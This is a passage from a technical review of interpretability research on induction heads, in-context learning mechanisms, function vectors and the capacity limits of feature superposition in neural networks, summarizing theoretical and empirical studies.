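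Muşat and colleagues calculated when each of the three quantities passes a fixed threshold. The output comes first, after a time proportional to N. With attention spread evenly, the correct label makes up only about 1/N of the average, so the signal weakens as the context grows. Matching comes next, after a time proportional to N², because the untrained first layer passes on only a faint trace of each item, which weakens the signal by another factor of N. The first layer then receives a strong signal and passes its threshold soon after. The total time is therefore also proportional to N², so in long contexts doubling the number of pairs makes formation take about four times as long.

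The order is the same as in the Shakespeare experiments, although the task, architecture and method of analysis differ. The timing result needs the stronger assumptions that only the three quantities can change, that the input vectors are exactly perpendicular, and that the correct pair is always the last one in the context.

### Is the change a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's preferred state as a quantity such as temperature varies. In a first-order transition, like those in the toy model of superposition, the state jumps. In a second-order transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated, the state changes continuously but with a sharp threshold. A crossover is a gradual change with no such threshold. A formula for how long induction heads take to form is not enough to distinguish these cases, because a crossover can also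 have a definite timescale.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question for one part of the circuit, the previous-token head. A single attention head has to learn to output the preceding token at every position in a sequence of L random tokens, drawn from an alphabet of size V. At the first position, the correct output is the last token of the sequence.

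The team calculated which attention pattern is most probable after the model has seen P training sequences, rather than following the weights through training. Each pattern has a value called the action, which combines how badly the pattern fits the data with how improbable it was before training. The pattern with the lowest action is the most probable. As P grows, fitting the data matters more.

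An attention pattern is a table of L × L numbers, but because all positions play the same role in the task, Lavie and colleagues could describe it with two:

G = c₁ · U/L + c_G · S/√L

U is a table of ones. S has a one wherever a position attends to the position before it and zeros elsewhere. So c₁ measures even attention to the whole sequence, called pooling, and c_G measures copying from the previous position. Physicists call such summary quantities order parameters.

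The result was first derived for linear attention, which uses the raw scores without a softmax. With very little data, both order parameters are zero and the head does nothing. Reversing the signs of both leaves the action unchanged, so zero is a balance point between two equivalent solutions. In the theory, zero becomes unstable at P ≈ 23 and c₁ moves away from it continuously, which is a second-order transition. The description of the experiments puts this transition at about 100 sequences. At a few hundred sequences, copying gradually replaces pooling. This second change is only a crossover, because the model has already settled on one of the two equivalent solutions.

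In softmax attention, by contrast, the weights must add up to one, so more copying means less pooling, and only one order parameter is free. An untrained head already attends evenly. The action then has two minima, one with nearly even attention and one with strong copying. As P increases, the copying minimum improves relative to the other, and the two are equally good near P = 300. Above that value, the most probable pattern jumps to copying without passing through intermediate values. This is a first-order transition, and the loss drops abruptly.

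Intermediate amounts of copying are not favored because softmax attention grows exponentially with the score. In a sequence of 25 tokens, a head that attends evenly gives each position 4% of its attention. Raising the previous position's score by 1, 2, or 3 increases its share to about 10%, 24%, or 46%, so each additional point has a larger effect than the last. The penalty for moving away from the untrained state grows only with the square of the score, while the improvement in fit grows, at first, roughly with the square of the extra attention. Strong copying can therefore improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty when weak copying does not. In linear attention, the attention is proportional to the score, so the penalty and the improvement in fit start out growing at the same rate, and the head can begin with a little copying.

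The theory also predicts how much data each kind of attention needs. For softmax the threshold grows roughly as L ln² L, and for linear attention the crossover to copying grows as L^{3/2} V^{1/2}. Softmax heads therefore learn more abruptly but need less data when sequences are long. Networks trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, followed the predictions closely. All the softmax runs reached the best solution, but some linear attention runs got stuck in worse ones, and the reported results exclude those runs.

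This is the most precise account of the sudden change, but it covers only the first half of the circuit. It describes a jump in the best pattern as the dataset grows, not a jump between two steps of one training run. Data and training time increase together in pretraining, where a model usually sees each text only once or a few times, but the theory does not describe how the weights change during that process.

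The task also gives the head the right answer directly. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head gets its training signal through the second layer, and other theories attribute the long plateau to that dependence. Lavie and colleagues removed the dependence and still found a jump, so the softmax may be a separate cause of abruptness. The clamping experiments offer some evidence against this, since a softmax head learned to match almost smoothly once the other parts were in place. But those sequences had only five positions, so the softmax's effect had much less room to accelerate.

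Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning, so an observer could not tell from the model's behavior that copying was about to appear. That would matter to anyone hoping to detect dangerous abilities before they emerge. The timing may still be predictable, since their formula gives the location of the threshold in advance.

### Predicting the change in language models

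Timing is also predictable in models trained on ordinary text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models in the style of GPT-2, with 50 to 350 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences in each training update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also analyzed existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before induction heads appeared closely followed

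U = e^{13.26} / (B^{0.37} C^{0.62})

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before induction heads form. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by about 23% but increases tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, which supports the 2022 finding that models of very different sizes form induction heads at about the same point. The formula may also explain why different studies have reported very different token counts.

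According to the formula, longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed for induction heads to form, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that they lengthen training in a theoretical task. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text also gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update and more repeated pairs. In the theoretical task, each sequence has only one graded answer regardless of length, so only the added difficulty remains. When training is measured in tokens instead of updates, each doubling of context length delays induction heads by about 30% in real text too.

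How suddenly induction heads form depends partly on how much the training text repeats. When the text had more repeated pairs, with batch and context sizes fixed, the attention measure rose more steeply but did not start rising significantly earlier. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

A follow-up experiment used artificial text to vary two quantities separately. Frequency is how often a token reappears after an earlier pair, as in A B … A, and reliability is how often B then follows again. For example, induction heads form when A reappears at 10% of positions and B follows 90% of the time, but not when these numbers are reversed, although the number of completed repetitions is the same. In the reversed case, copying B would usually give the wrong answer, so the model gains little from learning to do it.

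Repetition alone was not enough. In another experiment, the researchers made each token statistically independent of the one before, then added repeated pairs. No head passed the attention test even at the highest rate of repetition, although other measures showed partial induction behavior. When repetition was near the minimum, induction heads formed only if the tokens fell into categories and a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language.

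The formula fits the observations but does not identify a mechanism. The researchers themselves trained only models of up to 350 million parameters, and they tested only six combinations of settings with more than one random seed. The formula also does not justify making induction heads appear as early as possible. With a fixed amount of data and a context size of 1,024, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64, although larger batches produced induction heads after fewer updates. The formula does not show whether the heads are responsible for few-shot learning.

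### The heads change after the ability appears

All these theories describe how a circuit forms and treat it as finished once it works. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked individual heads through the pretraining of three public models with about a billion active parameters each. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a baseline level. Xu compared the first heads to pass this test with those that passed it at the end of training. The overlap in the table is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

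| Model | Tokens in full training run | Tokens when induction heads first appear | Overlap of first and final heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | About 6 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 trillion | About 10 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 trillion | 20 billion or earlier | 0.29 |

The ability appears within the first few percent of training, but only about a third of the heads are the same at the end. In OLMo, the difference comes from heads that joined later. In the other two models, strong early heads also lost the pattern. The two strongest in OLMoE fell from 165 to 3 times the baseline and from 156 to 1 times the baseline.

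Some of the heads that stopped passing the test were still useful. Xu removed them from the final models and measured accuracy on an artificial induction task. Removing heads that had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of the text whatever it contains, made no measurable difference. One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead started attending to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop given that the full model scored only about 4 to 5%. Removing another OLMoE head, which had attended to repeated tokens throughout training and never passed the induction test, had a similar effect.

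Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of an alternative mechanism in which one step is finding the previous copy of a token. A test that measures only attention to the token after that copy will miss heads that do this step, so part of the apparent turnover is heads changing roles within the circuit. In Pythia, however, the lost heads all became attention sinks and left the circuit completely.

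Xu also found a possible early warning. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the outputs began to vary in many more directions at about 0.5 billion tokens, when the head showed no induction. The head passed the induction test only at the 6-billion-token snapshot. The number of directions also rose at or before induction in all ten heads Xu examined across the three models. This weakens the idea that induction heads appear without warning in practice. But the number rises for many kinds of specialized heads, so an observer could tell that a head was changing but not what it would do.

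The study has at most ten snapshots per model, so it cannot show how abruptly the heads formed or test the order that the theories predict. In Pythia, for example, there is no snapshot between 1 and 6 billion tokens, and previous-token heads become common at the same snapshot as induction heads. Each model is also a single training run, so another run might keep or lose different heads. The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found may explain why turnover does so little harm, because a model with several heads that do the same job can lose one without losing the ability. Most theories that derive formation times or thresholds allow only one head per layer, so they cannot describe this turnover.

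## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large language models?

The answer depends on the kind of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's loss falls later in a text, because this doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected this measure, which later researchers call the token-loss difference, to correlate on average with few-shot learning, where the model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt.

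In-context learning can require more than copying. Copying is enough to predict a name that recurs in a text, but the correct continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which an induction head can't copy because it isn't in the prompt. Researchers call tasks like this abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

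Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning in two public models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's attention heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% with their averages over other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

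In one task, the models had to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if the letters alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. Without examples, both models were right about half the time. The table gives their accuracy with ten examples.

| | Llama-3-8B (%) | InternLM2-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Without 1% of heads, random | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Without 1% of heads, induction | 59.7 | 73.4 |
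| Without 3% of heads, random | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Without 3% of heads, induction | 51.5 | 72.5 |

The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1% of its heads reduced the benefit of examples by 63.8% if the heads were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. Hate speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

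In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing the heads did. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that removing prefix-matching heads also sharply reduces in-context learning in SpiritLM, a model of speech and text.

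These experiments show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they account for most of it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) illustrates this with a synthetic copying test. In a model with 70 million parameters, removing the top induction head lowered the score by 1.41, less than the 2.16 drop from removing the MLP in the same layer.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They gave a model correct examples of a task, such as producing antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token. Next they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then inserted one head's average output from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Adding up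 the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives the task's function vector:

vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the selected heads

where āₜ is a head's average output on task t.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues built the vector from ten of the 448 heads. Adding it to the model's hidden state raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model gets right when it sees ten examples.

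The vector v triggers a computation in later layers rather than simply moving one word's representation to another's. If adding v turned the representation of "hot" into that of "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would give back the original representation, so v would have to be zero.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the vector from several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors from each one alone. When some examples fit two possible tasks, the heads attend more to the examples that fit only one. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the heads that respond to the task support the right answer and others suppress it.

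### Which heads matter more?

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads usually ranked as high on function-vector scores. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry function vectors.

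To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

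The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although this gap narrowed as the models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind did no more damage than removing random heads.

This may explain much of the effect that Crosbie and Shutova found, since they did not control for the overlap. Their attention experiment does not distinguish the two roles, because function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so blocking that attention would disable a head in either role. The tasks also differed. In the letter task, the model chooses between two labels already in the prompt, so copying is more useful there than in a task such as naming capitals.

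The comparison also somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design: an ordinary transformer, one that gained depth during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. But the last two relied more on induction heads for both measures than the ordinary transformer did, so the balance depends on architecture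 as well as size.

### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Induction heads could still be necessary during training even if the finished model hardly uses them for few-shot tasks. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then fell. No function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex one.

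Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a model that got little training signal for copying. They left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the text, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. They compared this model with an ordinary model of the same size, a billion parameters.

| | Ordinary model (%) | Copying suppressed (%) |
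|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| 34 abstractive tasks, end of training | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Same tasks, right answer never among the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying (93.5%), so the suppression depended on which tokens were left out. Function-vector heads still formed in the model with suppressed copying, and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The token-loss difference got worse during training even as the model learned abstractive tasks. On ordinary text, that measure seems to track mostly copying.

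This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not require strong induction heads or their sudden appearance. It does not rule out a role for weak ones, because prefix matching never disappeared completely. Accuracy was also low in both models, so harder abstractive tasks could depend on induction in ways this experiment would miss.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Induction activity increased, but few-shot performance did not improve consistently. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative damage to models trained only on natural text. The repeated sequences seem to have spread induction over more heads, so that the models depended less on any one of them.

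### Heads that copy concepts

For large models, the 2022 claim relied on induction heads that match and copy meanings as well as literal tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that do something like this in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

Feucht and colleagues use words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head makes "ax" more likely when the model is about to repeat the word but has not yet produced "w", that head is probably copying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. These heads attend to the end of the word they are about to copy, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to its first token, and the two groups overlap little.

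In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect the copying of nonsense. Removing token-level induction heads lowered accuracy on copying nonsense but did not affect the other three tasks. The model could still copy English words after either change. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-level heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. The results for Pythia were less clear.

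They also moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the word to translate in the first prompt meant "child", the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function-vector heads changed the output language but not the word's meaning. In translation, concept heads therefore supply the meaning and function-vector heads supply the task, although in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

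These results support the idea that large models copy meanings, but mostly with different heads from those that pass the random-token test. Counting concept heads as induction heads makes the 2022 claim more plausible but also weaker, because we can then infer little about the broader mechanism from evidence about literal copying.

### In-context learning as regression

A separate line of academic research began with the statistical question of whether a transformer can learn a new function from examples in its prompt. In the basic version, the prompt lists pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a new input x_q. The weights w differ between prompts, so the model cannot memorize them. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained on such prompts predict about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues then showed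 how a transformer could run known algorithms for this problem, including gradient descent.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found a particularly simple construction. Start from w = 0 and take one gradient step of size η on the average squared error over n examples, with the usual factor of ½. The new weights are (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is

(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

This is linear attention with x_q as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. Induction is a special case in which each xᵢ is a token, represented by a unit vector perpendicular to that of every different token, and yᵢ is the token that followed it. The dot product is then 1 for earlier copies of the current token and 0 for all other tokens, so the sum returns whatever followed those copies.

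Unlike research on attention heads, the regression program explains how a model could learn a function it has never seen and how accurate it should be after a given number of examples. But the regression models were trained only on regression, so their success does not show that a language model uses gradient descent to name capitals. In that task, the examples mainly need to identify a relation the model already knows, and function vectors explain how this information reaches the answer.

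Small theoretical models can identify tasks in this way too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences from K Markov chains. The model condenses each sequence into a vector. During training, the information in this vector about which chain produced the sequence approaches log₂ K bits, which is enough to identify the chain. Replacing the vector with one from another chain's sequence makes the model predict according to that other chain.

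### In-context learning can fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can disappear after it appears, though most research in this area treats it as permanent. They trained small transformers to label an image after seeing eight labeled ones. Each kind of image always had the same label during training, so a model could either find the label in the prompt or memorize it. To test whether a model used the prompt, they assigned new labels at random.

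Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Deeper models also lost the ability. Training on more kinds of images slowed the decline, and penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the model's final strategy combines memorized labels with information from the prompt. This strategy shares parts of its circuit with in-context learning, so as it slowly develops, it first helps in-context learning emerge and later replaces it. The researchers also found a setup in which in-context learning lasts.

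Nobody has shown the same decline in an ordinary language model. In Pythia, few-shot accuracy rose gradually throughout training. Kapl and colleagues reproduced the decline with fixed labels, but when they changed the labels in every sequence, all their models reached nearly perfect accuracy. The decline therefore seems to require that models can rely on memorization instead of context, which is often impossible in natural text.

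### How far the 2022 claim holds

If in-context learning means that loss falls later in a text, the claim that induction heads explain it is well supported in small attention-only models. In models with about 0.3 to 7 billion parameters, there is good causal evidence that induction heads contribute to this effect, and that they contribute more than function-vector heads do, but there isn't good causal evidence that they account for most of it.

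Whether induction heads explain few-shot learning depends on whether the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Experiments on models with 8 and 20 billion parameters give strong evidence that heads with high induction scores help when the answer is a label in the prompt, though some of those heads may also carry function vectors. For abstractive tasks, where the answer is not in the prompt, there is fairly strong evidence from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters that ordinary induction heads are not the main mechanism.

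The claim remains untested in the largest models. Function vectors work in a model with 70 billion parameters, but this does not show how much induction heads contribute there. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers cannot remove attention heads from them to find out.

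## How many features can a layer store and read back?

Elhage and colleagues left open how many features a network can hold in superposition. The answer depends on the decoder, the rule that reads feature values back from the hidden vector. Even with two features, one decoder can recover almost everything from a vector while another recovers half.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, return to the toy model's antipodal pair, with directions +1 and −1, but make each feature 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The hidden number is

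h = x₁ − x₂

Two ReLUs then read the features back:

x₁′ = ReLU(h), x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

As before, this fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is active. If each feature is active with probability p = 1%, both are active on one input in 10,000. The ReLUs leave a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which is about 1% here.

A linear decoder does much worse. Its best estimate of x₁ is p + h/2. When only the first feature is active, this gives 0.51 instead of 1, and when only the second is active, it gives −0.49 instead of 0. Half the variance of each feature remains unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. More generally, if n uncorrelated features have equal variance and the hidden vector has m dimensions, any linear decoder leaves at least (n − m)/n of the total variance unexplained.

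The network could instead store one feature exactly and always output 0 for the other. Its expected squared error would be p, compared with 2p² for the shared axis, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. In the original toy model, sharing was better at any sparsity, because active features varied in strength and, when two were active, the network could still partly recover the stronger one.

Researchers often fit a linear decoder, called a linear probe, to test whether a network represents a feature. In this example, the probe would get a low score for a feature that two ReLUs recover almost perfectly.

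### How far apart can the directions be?

With more dimensions, a decoder can read feature i by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction. If all directions have length one, the result is

Wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ

The sum on the right is the interference. The Welch bound, a 1974 result from signal processing, limits how small the overlaps Wᵢ · Wⱼ can be. If n directions share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

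√( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

or more, ignoring sign. To prove this, put all the overlaps in an n × n table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of m numbers that add up to n must total at least n²/m, and this total equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the n(n − 1) other entries. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of their average.

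Sets of directions that reach the bound are called equiangular tight frames. Three directions in a plane reach it when they form a triangle, where every overlap is −1/2. The pentagon from the toy model has the smallest possible total of squared overlaps, 7.5, but it doesn't reach its bound of 0.61 because the overlaps are uneven. Neighbors overlap by 0.31 and the other pairs by −0.81.

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√m. Among a million features in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about 0.032. That much interference from one feature is harmless, but 16 active features could together contribute about 0.5, as much as a feature active at half strength.

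### Width for three kinds of recovery

Raw storage space is not the main limit. Specifying which 10 of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, which would fit in 23 numbers of 8 bits each. But if a network stored features this way, a small error in one number could point to a completely different feature. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) notes that such codes are also very hard to learn by gradient descent. Storing features as directions takes more space but tolerates small errors.

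Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be if one fixed linear map has to read every feature. At most k of the n features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and every estimate must be within ε of the true value for every such input. The encoder and decoder can be designed together. For a fixed ε, they proved that a width proportional to

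k² log n

is enough, and that the width must be at least proportional to

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

The second result requires ε < 1/2 and k small compared with n. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with width, but having many features active at once requires a much wider layer.

Garg and colleagues prove that the first width is enough by choosing directions at random. At this width, all pairs of directions probably overlap by less than ε/k, so the overlaps from k active features add up to an error of less than ε.

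The lower bound is harder to prove because the decoder may read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A decoder can still read "cat" perfectly by using a direction perpendicular to "happy". Garg and colleagues construct readable sets in which all the features point in nearly the same direction. The Welch bound concerns only overlaps between stored features, so it cannot establish the lower bound.

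The proof uses a table of how strongly each reading direction responds to each feature. A layer needs many dimensions to produce a table with entries near 1 on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2k interfering partners. At least k of them push its estimate in the same direction, and activating these together causes an error larger than ε.

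Sparse optimization needs far less width. Among the feature values that could have produced the hidden vector, it searches for those with the smallest total absolute value. Compressed-sensing researchers proved in 2006 that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to exactly recover every input in which at most k of n features are active, provided the encoder roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Suitable random matrices do this.

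A linear decoder also needs less width if it may fail on a few inputs. Vompa considered one set of k active features, chosen in advance, and random directions. Some of the interference then cancels. Without noise, every estimate is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The table below compares the widths for a million features with a permitted error of 0.5. The two linear columns also allow a 1% chance that the random directions fail.

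| Active features | One linear map, every pattern | One linear map, a pattern fixed in advance | Sparse optimization, every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,300 | 460 | 38 × constant |
| 10 | 26,000 | 1,500 | 115 × constant |
| 30 | 230,000 | 4,600 | 312 × constant |

The widths in the linear columns use explicit constants from the proofs and are sufficient, but may be larger than necessary. The compressed-sensing theorem doesn't specify its constant, so the last column shows only how the width grows. Going from 10 to 30 active features multiplies the width by 9, 3 and 2.7 in the three width columns, respectively.

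These linear guarantees are consistent with the earlier limit on explained variance. With 26,000 dimensions and a million uncorrelated features of equal variance, a linear decoder can explain at most 2.6% of the total variance. Small errors on nearly a million inactive features add up to far more than the variance of ten active ones, but each estimate can still be close enough to tell whether its feature is active. A threshold can then remove the small errors.

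The exponential growth also depends on holding k fixed. In the toy model, each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, so adding features also increases the number active at once. This is why the compressed-sensing limit that Elhage and colleagues cited grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number of features per dimension is proportional to 1/(p ln(1/p)). This expression is about 22 when features are active 1% of the time and about 145 when they are active 0.1% of the time.

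### Which decoder does the next layer resemble?

An MLP layer applies a linear map, adds a bias and then applies a nonlinear function, much like the toy model's decoder. Garg and colleagues proved that the nearly quadratic lower bound still applies to a decoder with a bias and any increasing activation function, even when features are 0 or 1 and the decoder only has to tell which are active. Because the activation function is increasing, if its output separates active from inactive cases, the linear part must already have separated them.

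The two-feature example is consistent with this result. When at most one feature is active, checking whether h is above 1/2 is enough to detect the first feature. The ReLU makes the estimated values much more accurate, but it cannot recover the features when both are active.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) analyzed this kind of decoder in more detail in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. When features are 0 or 1 and active at random, the decoder can identify all the active ones with high probability if their expected number is well below m/log n. This also requires the feature directions to be spread almost evenly, with small overlaps. For the decoder to work on every possible pattern of active features, at most about √m can be active at once.

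One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap either 1/7 or −1/7. If k features are active, the reading for an inactive feature can rise to k/7, and the reading for an active one can fall to 1 − (k − 1)/7. With three active features, these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them always works. With four, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. But the paper also shows a case with six active features where a threshold separates active from inactive features correctly, because the worst combination does not occur.

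The result for typical inputs is probably more relevant to a trained network, since training lowers the average loss and can tolerate rare failures. But the average-case proofs assume random directions or independent features, and real features often occur together. The random model would be too pessimistic if training arranged such features to interfere less, and too optimistic if they had similar directions and the network needed to tell them apart.

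A network might store features more densely than a single layer can read, because several layers together could recover them. Sparse optimization methods usually correct an estimate repeatedly, and Vompa points out that transformers can, in principle, implement such methods.

### What signal processing had already established

Much of this mathematics predates 2022. An early form of the Welch bound dates from 1955, and the random construction behind the k² log n result is standard. Vompa's scaling matches a 2021 result in hyperdimensional computing, which represents information as long random vectors. Compressed-sensing researchers had already seen similar gaps between average and worst-case performance.

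The lower bound of Garg and colleagues is the clearest addition. It uses older theorems but covers every combination of a linear encoder and a linear decoder. It also corrects the 2022 paper's assumption that storing features as directions gives the next layer linear access to them. A layer can be wide enough to store features linearly but too narrow for the next layer to read them linearly.

To find the exact limit for equiangular tight frames, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a result that also contributes to the older field. When there are more than m + 1 directions, at most one of them has mostly positive or mostly negative overlaps. Applying any of these bounds to a language model would still require knowing how many of its features are active at once and how their directions are arranged.

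### When does training share dimensions?

The width bounds describe what a well-designed encoder can do, but in a trained network, training also determines which features get space. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treated this as a problem of dividing a limited total among features in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They gave each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, which is algebraically the same as the feature dimensionality Dᵢ in the toy-models paper. The capacities can add up to at most m.

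The best way to divide capacity among features depends on how much the loss falls as each feature gets more. If the benefit diminishes, the best allocation is one where a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature. If the benefit increases, each feature should get a whole dimension or nothing. This explains why so many features in the toy models have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

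Capacity describes only the geometry of the feature directions. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 2/3, but if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero. No decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

To calculate when sharing is best, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

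L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term penalizes representing features with the wrong strength, and the second penalizes interference. The kurtosis κ, the average of xᵢ⁴, is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normal distribution.

If two features of importance 1 have a single neuron between them, giving the neuron to one feature results in a loss of κ − 1. Dividing it equally, with the best choice of weights, results in a loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is lower exactly when κ is above 3.

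Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 60%. The rarer the features, the more they can differ in importance and still share dimensions. At p = 50%, the most important feature sharing dimensions can be at most 1.3 times as important as the least important one sharing them. At p = 1%, the limit is about 90 times. Features too important to share get their own dimension, and those not important enough to share get none.

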